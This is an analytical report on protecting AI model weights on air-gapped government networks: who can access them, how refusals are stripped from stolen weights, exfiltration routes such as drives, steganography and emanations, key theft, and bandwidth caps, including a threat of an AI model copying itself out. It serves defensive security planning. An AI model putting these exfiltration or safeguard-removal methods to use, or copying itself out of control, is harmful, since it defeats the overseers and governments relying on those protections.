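# Insider and supply-chain threats to model weights in air-gapped government AI deployments

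## How governments run AI models on isolated networks

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has a copy, and enough of the right hardware, can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Google therefore keep their best weights in data centres that they or a cloud partner control, and sell access over the internet. Governments cannot buy AI that way for secret work because their classified networks have no connection to the internet, so the weights have to go to the government.

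Running a model on an isolated government network puts copies of its valuable weights on machines outside the developer's own data centres, within reach of people the developer did not hire. Isolation shuts out most remote hackers but does much less to stop insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to the system, including government staff, contractors and the vendor's own employees. It also does little to stop accidental or deliberate flaws introduced through the supply chain, which includes everyone and everything that contributes to the system, from training data and software to chips and repair services.

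### Weights, air gaps and where the machines stand

Model weights are stored as ordinary files. A large language model has billions of weights, sometimes more than a trillion, and developers often split them across dozens of files of a few gigabytes each. A few small files accompany them, such as one that describes the layout of the network and one that specifies how to split text into pieces the model can process. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at two bytes each, or 500 gigabytes if rounded to half a byte each, and either version fits on a drive that a person can carry.

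A copy of these files works as well as the original. If someone changes a small fraction of the numbers in them, the files will usually still load and the model will still answer questions. This report therefore distinguishes read access, the ability to copy the weights, from write access, the ability to change or replace them. Many people have only one of these kinds of access.

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. It still needs models, software patches and new documents, so data crosses the gap through controlled transfers, such as a drive that someone carries in or hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. An air-gapped network can link buildings in different cities over encrypted lines and give thousands of people access from inside the gap.

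Governments run AI models behind an air gap in roughly three ways. The first is a disconnected cloud region, a group of data centres that a commercial cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs for government customers using security-cleared employees. It offers much the same services as the public cloud, but only classified networks can reach it. The second is an on-premises appliance, a rack or more of servers that a vendor supplies with the software ready to run and the customer keeps in its own building. Google offers its Gemini models on isolated hardware of this kind. The third is a stand-alone supercomputer that the government already owns, to which the AI developer brings the weights. The three options can use identical files but differ in whose employees hold the administrator passwords.

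### The briefcases at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, used its own supercomputer, Venado. In January 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to install the company's latest o-series models, which reason through a problem before answering, on Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It also planned to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos and the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

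In May, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, according to Keating (2026) in a Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for installation on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, whose computers have no link to the wider internet. Scientists at the three laboratories queried the model from their desktop computers, as they would any chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on it.

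Public accounts do not quite agree on when Venado joined the classified network. Keating puts the move in August 2025. In a release dated 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory said the move happened "earlier this year" and that Venado was now running o3. Both can be right if Venado moved in the first weeks of August, though "earlier this year" would be a slightly odd way to describe something so recent.

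The date of Venado's move to the classified network affects who could have reached the o3 weights. According to Keating, the model first served a wide range of scientific research, and the later move cut off some of those projects. If so, the weights spent about three months on a machine with a different and probably larger group of users, then went onto the classified network along with whatever else was on the disks. If the laboratory had moved Venado before May, the weights went straight onto the classified network.

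The armed guards protected the weights for only one journey. The laboratory then had to protect the copy on Venado for as long as it remained there. Each replacement for o3 on a stand-alone machine also requires another delivery.

### The military's classified networks

The US Defense Department sorts cloud systems into impact levels according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for unclassified data, and IL6 covers data up to Secret. Above that is IL7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes it as supporting highly restricted data, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as designed for top secret and other critical national security information. These levels come with strict security requirements, but they grade the sensitivity of the customer's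 data, so an IL6 authorisation doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal or alter a model's weights.

Commercial language models reached classified systems in late 2024, when the AI company Anthropic made its model Claude available at up to the Secret level on a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside such systems.

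In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic, by then in a legal dispute with the department, was not among them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had wanted open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. This mix affects the threat because stealing a model's weights from a classified network gains an attacker little if anyone can already download them, but altering the copy that soldiers rely on is as serious as ever.

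The eight companies had signed agreements, but their models were not necessarily running yet. At the time, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised for the classified networks, and Federal News Network found no date for when the models would be available.

In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, the military's Palantir-built system for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier, and its users had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. The 90% is Michael's own estimate, and he had every reason to present the change as a success. Still, his account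 is good evidence that the military now uses models from at least two more companies for classified work.

This is separate from GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, which had over 1.3 million users by May. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August, but they were cleared only to IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal's users were using AI for unclassified work, and presumably far fewer people use it on classified networks.

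### Who can touch the weights

Take one set of weights and follow it from the company that trained it to the analyst who types a question.

The developer's staff handle the model first. Researchers train it, engineers store it, and a version is prepared for release. Government customers may get a separate version. The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partner companies' platforms in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before release, the developer's staff have both read and write access to the model, and the customer largely has to trust their work.

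The next group is couriers. At Los Alamos, the courier was an OpenAI representative with an armed escort. This group also includes whoever receives the drives and loads them onto the target machine, since someone could divert a drive or alter its contents at either end of the trip. In a disconnected cloud region, the people who bring approved files across the air gap do the same job.

In a cloud region, the weights sit on the cloud operator's machines, and the operator can strongly influence which models the government gets. A defence official told Defense One that Claude reached the classified networks first partly because it was the easiest to deploy on AWS, the largest contributor to the Pentagon's joint cloud programme (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). The operator may also have a say over changes. According to a secondhand summary by LLMBase,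 an Anthropic executive told a court that any update would need approval from both the government and the cloud provider (*Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing*, 2026).

The integrator connects the model to the software that people use. For Claude this was Palantir. *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in Scientific American, quotes a source close to the company as saying that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Someone in the integrator's position can therefore have enough write access to replace an entire model. The security review slows a swap down. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. So the barrier to a quick, unapproved swap is mostly procedural.

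System administrators manage accounts, storage and backups. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can open any file and inspect the memory of any running program, so this small group can usually copy the weights or replace them. Administrators may not be civil servants. For example, a private company, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy.

Maintainers look after the hardware. Venado, built by the computer maker HPE, contains 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a general-purpose processor with an AI accelerator, and at that scale parts fail. Replacing a drive or updating a circuit board's firmware (the built-in software that starts it up) requires physical access, and the work is often done by an engineer from the supplier. That engineer may have no account on the system but can still remove a failed drive that holds weights or install a new board that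 contains unauthorized components or code.

Users are by far the largest group and have the least access. They send text to the model and get text back, but they cannot access the weight files unless the system has a flaw.

Whether the developer stays involved after delivery varies by contract. Anthropic did not, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company has no access to its technology once the government has deployed it in a national security system. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic has also told an appeals court that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

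OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs its own "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model, and keeps updating the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. It also says that cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government. The contract papers behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) support the claim about engineers, since a February 2026 amendment provides for engineers whom OpenAI can send to combatant commands, among other places. The government redacted the whole section on system oversight, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI's people can replace the weights or only adjust the filters around them.

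Anthropic's arrangement looks better if insider risk is the only concern, because fewer people have access to the running system. However, the people who know the model best are not there to notice if it starts to behave strangely.

### The RAND levels and the SL5 draft

The usual vocabulary for how well someone protects weights comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

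- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the standard operations of the most capable state hacking organisations
- SL5: the top-priority operations of those same organisations, which a system at this level could plausibly (RAND went no further than that) defeat

An insider appears by name at SL3, but a state can recruit or plant one, so the threat does not end there.

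In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the top security level. It is designed to protect against an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. It calls for an air-gapped network containing "weight enclaves", isolated areas that run only approved software and physically limit how fast data can leave. Two authorised people must be present wherever the protected systems are located.

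The draft is a proposal to AI companies and binds neither them nor any government. It is also incomplete, since version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Thiergart and colleagues intend the full standard to build on IL6, the Pentagon's requirements for Secret data, by adding the further protection that weights need. They also model their staff vetting on government practice, calling it the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs", but leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

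## What an attacker gains from access to the weights

The people who handle a model on its way to a classified network have different kinds of access, so what an attacker would gain depends on whose position they hold. Some can only send queries, while others can copy or replace the weights. An attacker can also do a great deal of harm without touching the files by controlling the serving software, which loads the weights into memory, passes each prompt to the model and returns the answer.

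| Position | What becomes possible | Which defences stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Can only send queries | Wording requests to get past refusals; collecting answers to train another model; drawing out some memorised text | None outright: filters, logs, rate limits and account bans still apply |
| Can read the weights | Running the model anywhere; training away its refusals; practising attacks in private; searching it for memorised text | Everything outside the files, including filters, logs, rate limits, bans and updates; refusals last only until someone removes them |
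| Can change the weights | Planting hidden behaviour; removing refusals for every user; making the model worse at chosen tasks | Refusals, and any assurance from earlier tests, which examined a different set of weights |
| Controls the serving software | Reading and rewriting every prompt and answer; switching off filters; substituting another model; usually, copying the weights | Filters and logs that run in the same software; checks on the weight files, which find nothing wrong |

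The positions overlap because the serving software has to load the weights, so whoever controls it can usually copy them too. Theft mostly hurts the developer and whoever the thief later uses the model against, while the government's copy keeps working. Altering the weights or serving software hurts the government, which may act on the model's answers. A vendor and its customer can therefore disagree in good faith about which threat to spend money on preventing.

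### Which safeguards a thief leaves behind

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and because this training changes the weights, a thief who copies them also gets the refusals. The thief does not get the protections that developers put around the model: filters that screen prompts and answers, logs of who asked what, limits on how many queries an account can send, and staff who can ban the account.

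An attacker who has the weights is much like someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that anyone who holds such a model can trivially disable its filters, and that nobody can monitor all the copies from one place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, expect a stolen closed model to pose similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations. They add that a thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful.

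Refusals trained into the weights are easy to undo. A developer creates them by training the model on examples of the desired behaviour, and anyone with the weights can train it again on different examples. This takes a tiny fraction of the original effort because the model keeps what it has learned about subjects such as chemistry or computer networks, and only its refusals have to change.

To use a stolen model, a thief also needs its architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run it, according to RAND (2024). RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights, though the file that describes it is often stored beside them. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.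 The very largest models need racks of specialised servers, so a lone thief could not run one at home, but a state or anyone able to rent the machines could.

### How cheaply people remove refusals

The best evidence on refusals comes from open-weight models, because researchers can legally run the same attacks on them that a thief would run on a stolen model.

In July 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point published *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes a pilot study by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, asking each question once without trying to argue. Overall, the models refused outright 57% of the time. Someone had removed the safety training from two of the models, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

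CTC at West Point also cites a 2023 result in which researchers spent less than $200, using a single graphics card, to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1%. That cost is a rough guide at best, because the model is now old, hardware and methods have improved, and the leading models have grown. Size alone does not seem to prevent an attacker from removing refusals, since researchers have done it on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The altered models sometimes perform measurably worse than the originals, which would matter to a thief who wanted the model for its ability.

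Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (2026) presents a toolkit for testing such defences and applies it to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. It notes that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps.

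A more hopeful idea is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes no dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist hostile retraining ten times as effectively as defences added later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a paper from October 2026, weakens the case considerably. It shows that a model trained on unfiltered data can be given the same apparent resistance with little compute by changing its parameterisation, roughly the way its numbers are arranged. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. Filtering would also suit some classified work poorly, since a nuclear weapons laboratory presumably wants a model that has learned nuclear physics.

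The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted cleverly worded requests. CAISI noted that, whatever the result, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

### Practising on an exact copy

An attacker who wants to manipulate a hosted model has to send every attempt to the company that runs it, which may notice, ban the account and fix the weakness. With a copy of the weights, the attacker can make millions of attempts that nobody sees. They can also calculate how each small change to a prompt shifts the model's answer, which is much faster than guessing. An attack that works on the copy should usually work on the original, because the weights are the same, although filters and standing instructions around the original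 may still block it.

An air gap does not fully prevent such attacks because text still crosses it. Analysts feed reports, web pages and captured documents to the model, so an attacker with no account on the network could hide tested wording in a document likely to end up there. Even an approximate copy of the model helps an attacker, and Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

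If the stolen model is also sold to the public, an attack developed using its weights exposes every other customer on the same version. The attack may stop working when the developer changes the model. The developer can update a commercial service overnight, but an isolated network has to wait for the new version to be delivered.

### Why nobody can undo a theft

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model but had no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had. A careful thief would be in an even stronger position, because the developer might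 never learn that another copy exists.

Few such losses are publicly documented. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. These findings are compatible because both models leaked after their developers had shared them with selected outsiders. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A government contractor with a copy of the weights is in much the same position as that customer.

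The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, and a government that discovered a theft from a classified network would have good reasons to keep quiet.

### When the weights contain government secrets

A government may fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised material such as its own intelligence reports. The model can then memorise parts of those reports, which means its weights store passages closely enough for someone to extract them word for word.

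Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage exactly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The rate rose with model size and with the number of times a passage appeared in the data.

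A model can memorize some books far more than others, which an average would hide. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan et al., 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce 50-token excerpts from 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time when given the preceding text. The figure was far lower for most other books. The method uses the exact probability that the model assigns to each token, which anyone with the weights can calculate but an ordinary user often cannot see.

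Both studies used public text, so neither gives a rate for a model fine-tuned on classified reports. Fine-tuning usually uses a small collection of text and often goes over it several times, which could make memorisation worse. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates and training less.

Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, "generating in new form" information that is already classified counts as derivative classification, and whoever does it must mark the result to match the source. The order predates large language models, but on a plain reading it covers weights that can reproduce a Secret report. Testers cannot easily show that a model is unable to reproduce classified text, because a better extraction attempt may succeed where earlier ones failed. The cautious course is to classify fine-tuned weights at the level of the most sensitive material used to train them.

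Once a government trains a model on secret documents, the weights file holds both the developer's trade secrets and the government's secrets, so the developer cannot take the model back to its own offices to diagnose faults. The training also makes it worth stealing an open-weight model that nobody would have bothered to steal before. A government can avoid much of this by leaving the weights unchanged and having the software look up relevant documents when a user asks a question, but whoever controls the serving software can then read those documents.

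### Copying a model from its answers

Some attackers who want a model's abilities don't need its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a "teacher". AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Just Security, a national security law publication, describes the practice as adversarial when companies use fraudulent accounts and get around defences to collect answers from another developer's model.

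In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that companies based in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of relay services that hide where requests come from.

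NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was released until the second half of 2025. This doesn't undermine the general charge, but it suggests that the lists were compiled loosely.

Distillation gives an attacker less than theft does. The attacker needs a capable model to start from and has to pay to train it, and the resulting model only approximates the original. It is also less useful for practicing attacks on the original because its weights are different. Distillation queries also leave traces, and the three immediate measures the agencies recommend all depend on them: companies should watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they see with one another. None of these measures would work against someone who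 already had the weights.

An air gap keeps outsiders from distilling the copy behind it, but this helps little if the developer sells the same model over the internet. It matters more for versions made only for governments, though an insider could still distil one of those by saving its answers to train another model. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, far less than the weights of a large model, but someone would have to generate all that text without being noticed.

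### Whether isolation lowers the stakes

An air gap removes the largest group of attackers, the people who would try to break in over the internet, and makes it harder to move a very large file out unnoticed. These substantial benefits make theft less likely, but a thief who gets a copy out can do the same things with it as with one stolen from a commercial data centre.

Isolation may also remove some protection that ordinary customers have. The developer of a commercial service watches for misuse across millions of users, but on a classified network it may see nothing. Anthropic, for example, cannot read Claude Gov's risk scores. OpenAI says it keeps running its protections under its own agreement, so the loss depends on the contract. The government can do its own monitoring, and it has the advantage of knowing who its users are. However, its security staff may have less experience recognizing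 attacks on language models, and secrecy makes it harder for them to share information with companies that see attacks every day.

Fixes also reach air-gapped deployments more slowly. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty GPT-4o update centrally, but an isolated copy of a faulty model stays in use until someone approves a replacement and carries it in. If the flaw is public, attackers can study it in the meantime.

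The same delay affects the ordinary software around the model, and AI has made it more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI, an American research group, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. An attacker would still need a way to deliver such an attack across the air gap, but would have months to find one if the network installs fixes that late.

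### How much a theft matters when good models are free

On most measures, open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so a thief might seem to gain little from stealing a closed model's weights. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. In October, it estimated a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more to most governments that would steal a model.

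The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar answer using a different method. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only matched closed models from about seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar models become available without safeguards. Theft of a closed model's weights would deprive defenders of that time.

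Counting in months can also understate the difference. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company published its weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to develop working attacks. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

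In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' surrounding safeguards for these tests, so the results are close to what someone who stole the weights would get. According to the September warning, Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, so the gap in results roughly indicates how much capability distillation can fail to copy.

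People who work on AI security still rank theft near the top of their concerns. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), who rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important priority. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

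How much a theft matters depends largely on the model's age. OpenAI released o3, the model it delivered to Los Alamos, in April 2025, and anyone can now download a model as capable as OpenAI's much later GPT-5.2. If the o3 files are still on Venado, a thief would gain little capability from them. The files would mainly help the thief prepare attacks on the laboratory's own system, or recover secrets if the laboratory had fine-tuned the model on its own data. A copy of this year's best closed model would put a hostile state several months ahead of what it could download, and would give it an ability on some cyber tasks that no open-weight model tested in July had shown.

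## How weights could be copied out of an isolated network

Someone with read access to the weights on a classified network can easily copy them within that network. To use the copy freely, the thief has to move up to a terabyte or two of data to a machine outside, and the network has no internet connection to send it over. Data can leave in other ways, most of which exist because people need them to do their jobs.

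### The routes out

The obvious way to copy weights out is to carry them on a small drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The o3 model was brought into Los Alamos in a briefcase, and a model can be taken out the same way. Administrators of classified systems usually block unregistered drives, and guards may search people as they leave, which deters most ordinary users. These measures are weaker against the small group whose job is to carry files in and out, because they are expected to have drives with them.

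Data also leaves through approved transfers to less classified networks. An analyst may need to send an unclassified summary to a colleague, or a technician may need to send an error log to a vendor. These files usually pass through a guard, a system between the two networks that checks each file's format and contents, sometimes alongside a human reviewer. A guard should easily detect a terabyte of weights, but small pieces hidden inside ordinary-looking files (steganography) would be harder to detect. The security controls of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Thiergart and colleagues use as the base for their SL5 draft, include monitoring for steganography. If each file could hide a megabyte and the thief sent 100 files a day, copying out a terabyte would take 27 years.

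Backups contain the same weights as the live system, and often fewer people watch them. Retired drives that have failed or been wiped carelessly may also hold readable data, so classified sites tend to destroy old drives and give up the warranty refund. This works only if someone checks that the destroyed drive is the one removed from the server. Large storage systems spread files over many drives, so one stolen drive may hold only fragments of a model. But the servers that run a model often keep a complete copy on their own disks so that they can restart quickly, which makes those disks much more useful to a thief.

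Weights could also leave on maintenance equipment, which is easy to overlook. An engineer may connect a laptop or diagnostic tool to a faulty server, and either can store data. When a program crashes, the machine may also save everything in memory to a file to help diagnose the fault. On a server running an AI model, that file can include weights, so a vendor that asks for it may unintentionally end up with part of the model on its office network. A site can prevent this by keeping maintenance equipment permanently inside and having vendors diagnose faults there, although this makes repairs slower.

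Finally, computers give off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and the power they draw varies slightly as they work. An attacker who controls the software on a machine can vary its activity to send data to a nearby receiver through these signals. Researchers have demonstrated many versions, usually over short distances and at rates from a few bits to a few thousand bits a second. Governments have worried about such leaks for decades, and the US standards for limiting them are called TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding and power conditioning in protected buildings, with further shielding around the racks that process the weights. They also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected areas, and want any wireless hardware inside equipment there physically removed or disabled.

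### How long a terabyte takes

These routes differ enormously in how much data they can carry. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Storing them at 4 bits each halves that, usually with only a modest loss of quality. The time a thief needs is the number of bits divided by the speed of the route. The last column gives the time for a 256-bit encryption key, the secret number that unlocks encrypted files.

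| Speed | 1 terabyte | 500 gigabytes | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | Far less than a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 13 years | About 0.03 seconds |
| 10 bits a second | 25,000 years | 13,000 years | 26 seconds |

A common type of USB port is rated at ten gigabits a second. Real drives are often slower, but a person with a portable drive and an unblocked port could still copy the model during a lunch break. At one megabit a second, which is slow for a home internet connection, a thief would have to go unnoticed for three months. Ten kilobits a second is slower than an old dial-up modem.

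In 2024, RAND gave the large size of leading models as a reason that theft should be easier to monitor or prevent. Its interviews and analysis concerned AI companies, whose models have to be available online. An isolated network has an advantage because it doesn't need a fast connection to the outside world.

A slow theft may also finish too late to be useful. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind closed ones, so a thief who wants a closed model for its ability has perhaps six months before something similar is free to download. Moving a terabyte in that time takes a continuous rate of about 500 kilobits a second, far more than the radio signals and hidden messages described above can carry. The thief also usually needs nearly the whole model, because a network missing a large part of its weights will typically produce nonsense. A defender who notices the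 leak when it is two-thirds done has therefore probably prevented the theft, whereas with stolen documents two-thirds of the damage would already have happened.

Some thieves have more time to copy the weights. Someone who wants them to practise attacks on the government's own system has until the government replaces that version of the model, which can take a long time on an isolated network. If the government has trained the model on secret reports, the weights may be worth having for as long as the reports are secret, which can be decades.

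### Encryption moves the problem to the keys

A government can encrypt the weights wherever it stores them, so that anyone who takes a drive or backup tape can't read the weights without the key. This is cheap and worth doing because it protects the weights if a courier loses a drive or a repair engineer steals one.

However, the thief can now take the encrypted files and the key separately. The files are large, but they sit in places that people may guard less carefully, such as a backup store or a box of failed drives. The key is only 256 bits, the size of 32 letters of plain text, so someone could copy it onto a scrap of paper. As the table shows, even a signal of 10 bits a second would carry it out in under half a minute. Any bandwidth limit that allows useful work would also let the key through.

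A thief could take an encrypted backup and steal the key later. The first theft might look like a minor incident because the drive was encrypted. An organisation that loses an encrypted drive therefore has to destroy every copy of its key or protect the key for as long as the weights matter.

If each delivery of a model is encrypted with its own key, a stolen key can decrypt only that delivery. Administrators can also erase the key when the model goes out of service, which makes forgotten backups unreadable. Erasing the key doesn't help if someone has already copied it, so keys are usually kept in dedicated hardware that can use them without releasing them, though that hardware has its own weaknesses.

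Encryption in storage also doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. The processors need the unencrypted values, so the system decrypts the weights when it loads them. On an ordinary server, an administrator who can inspect memory can then read them without the key.

### The bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft takes advantage of the large size of model weights. Only the systems that need the weights sit inside a weight enclave, and most users send their requests from the wider air-gapped network around it. Thiergart and colleagues would put hardware at the enclave's boundary that limits how many bits can leave each second, regardless of what software on either side does.

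A cap on the rate of outgoing data doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Monitoring can miss a leak, and a skilled attacker may disguise one as normal traffic, but if the hardware works, the attacker still cannot send data out of the enclave faster than the cap allows. This also holds when the attacker is software, and the draft's list of threats includes an AI model that tries to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues still want monitoring and traffic analysis alongside the cap, and the NIST control they build on requires organisations to test whether data can get out.

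They leave each organisation to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. If a government wanted the theft of a one-terabyte model to take five years, the cap would be about 50 kilobits a second. At roughly four bytes a token, this would allow about 1,600 tokens of text a second, or 137 million a day. At 500 tokens an answer, users could receive about 270,000 answers a day, provided they spread their requests evenly. That is plenty for a weapons laboratory or a few thousand analysts.

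All of this assumes, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the network. If they aren't, the organisation needs other controls. Several things can weaken this assumption.

Heavy use increases the network capacity a service needs. If a classified service had as many users as the Pentagon's unclassified portal GenAI.mil, about 1.3 million, and each received one 1,000-token answer a day, the answers would total 5.2 gigabytes a day. A connection with just enough capacity for that traffic could carry a terabyte in a little over six months. Images and video would need more capacity, as would AI agents that work for hours and produce a lot of text.

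Compression also helps the thief. Reducing the weights from 8 bits each to 4 cuts the copying time from five years to two and a half. Reducing them to 2 bits would cut it to 15 months, though this would probably degrade the model more. A thief may accept that, since a degraded copy of a very good model can still be better than anything else available. Whoever sets the cap should therefore base it on the smallest version still worth stealing, which will shrink as compression methods improve.

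The cap protects small models poorly. A model with 10 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 5 gigabytes and could be copied out in nine days under the 50-kilobit-per-second cap. A government that fine-tunes an open-weight model may be even more exposed, because a thief can download the original and needs to steal only the changes. These changes are the part most likely to contain the government's secrets, and some common fine-tuning methods store them in a separate file of perhaps a few hundred megabytes. A 200-megabyte file would take about nine hours to copy out.

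The model's answers are also valuable because they could be used to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The same cap that would delay the theft of the weights for five years would let a billion tokens of answers through in a little over a week. More people could then reach the answers on the wider isolated network, although the thief would still have to get them across the air gap.

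Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to keep outgoing traffic small. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one before sending them out. A powerful model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to a weaker model outside. Systems that need a lot of data could also move into the enclave, where their traffic wouldn't count against the cap. That last suggestion is in tension with the draft's aim of keeping very little software in the enclave, because each program moved in is another one running close to the weights.

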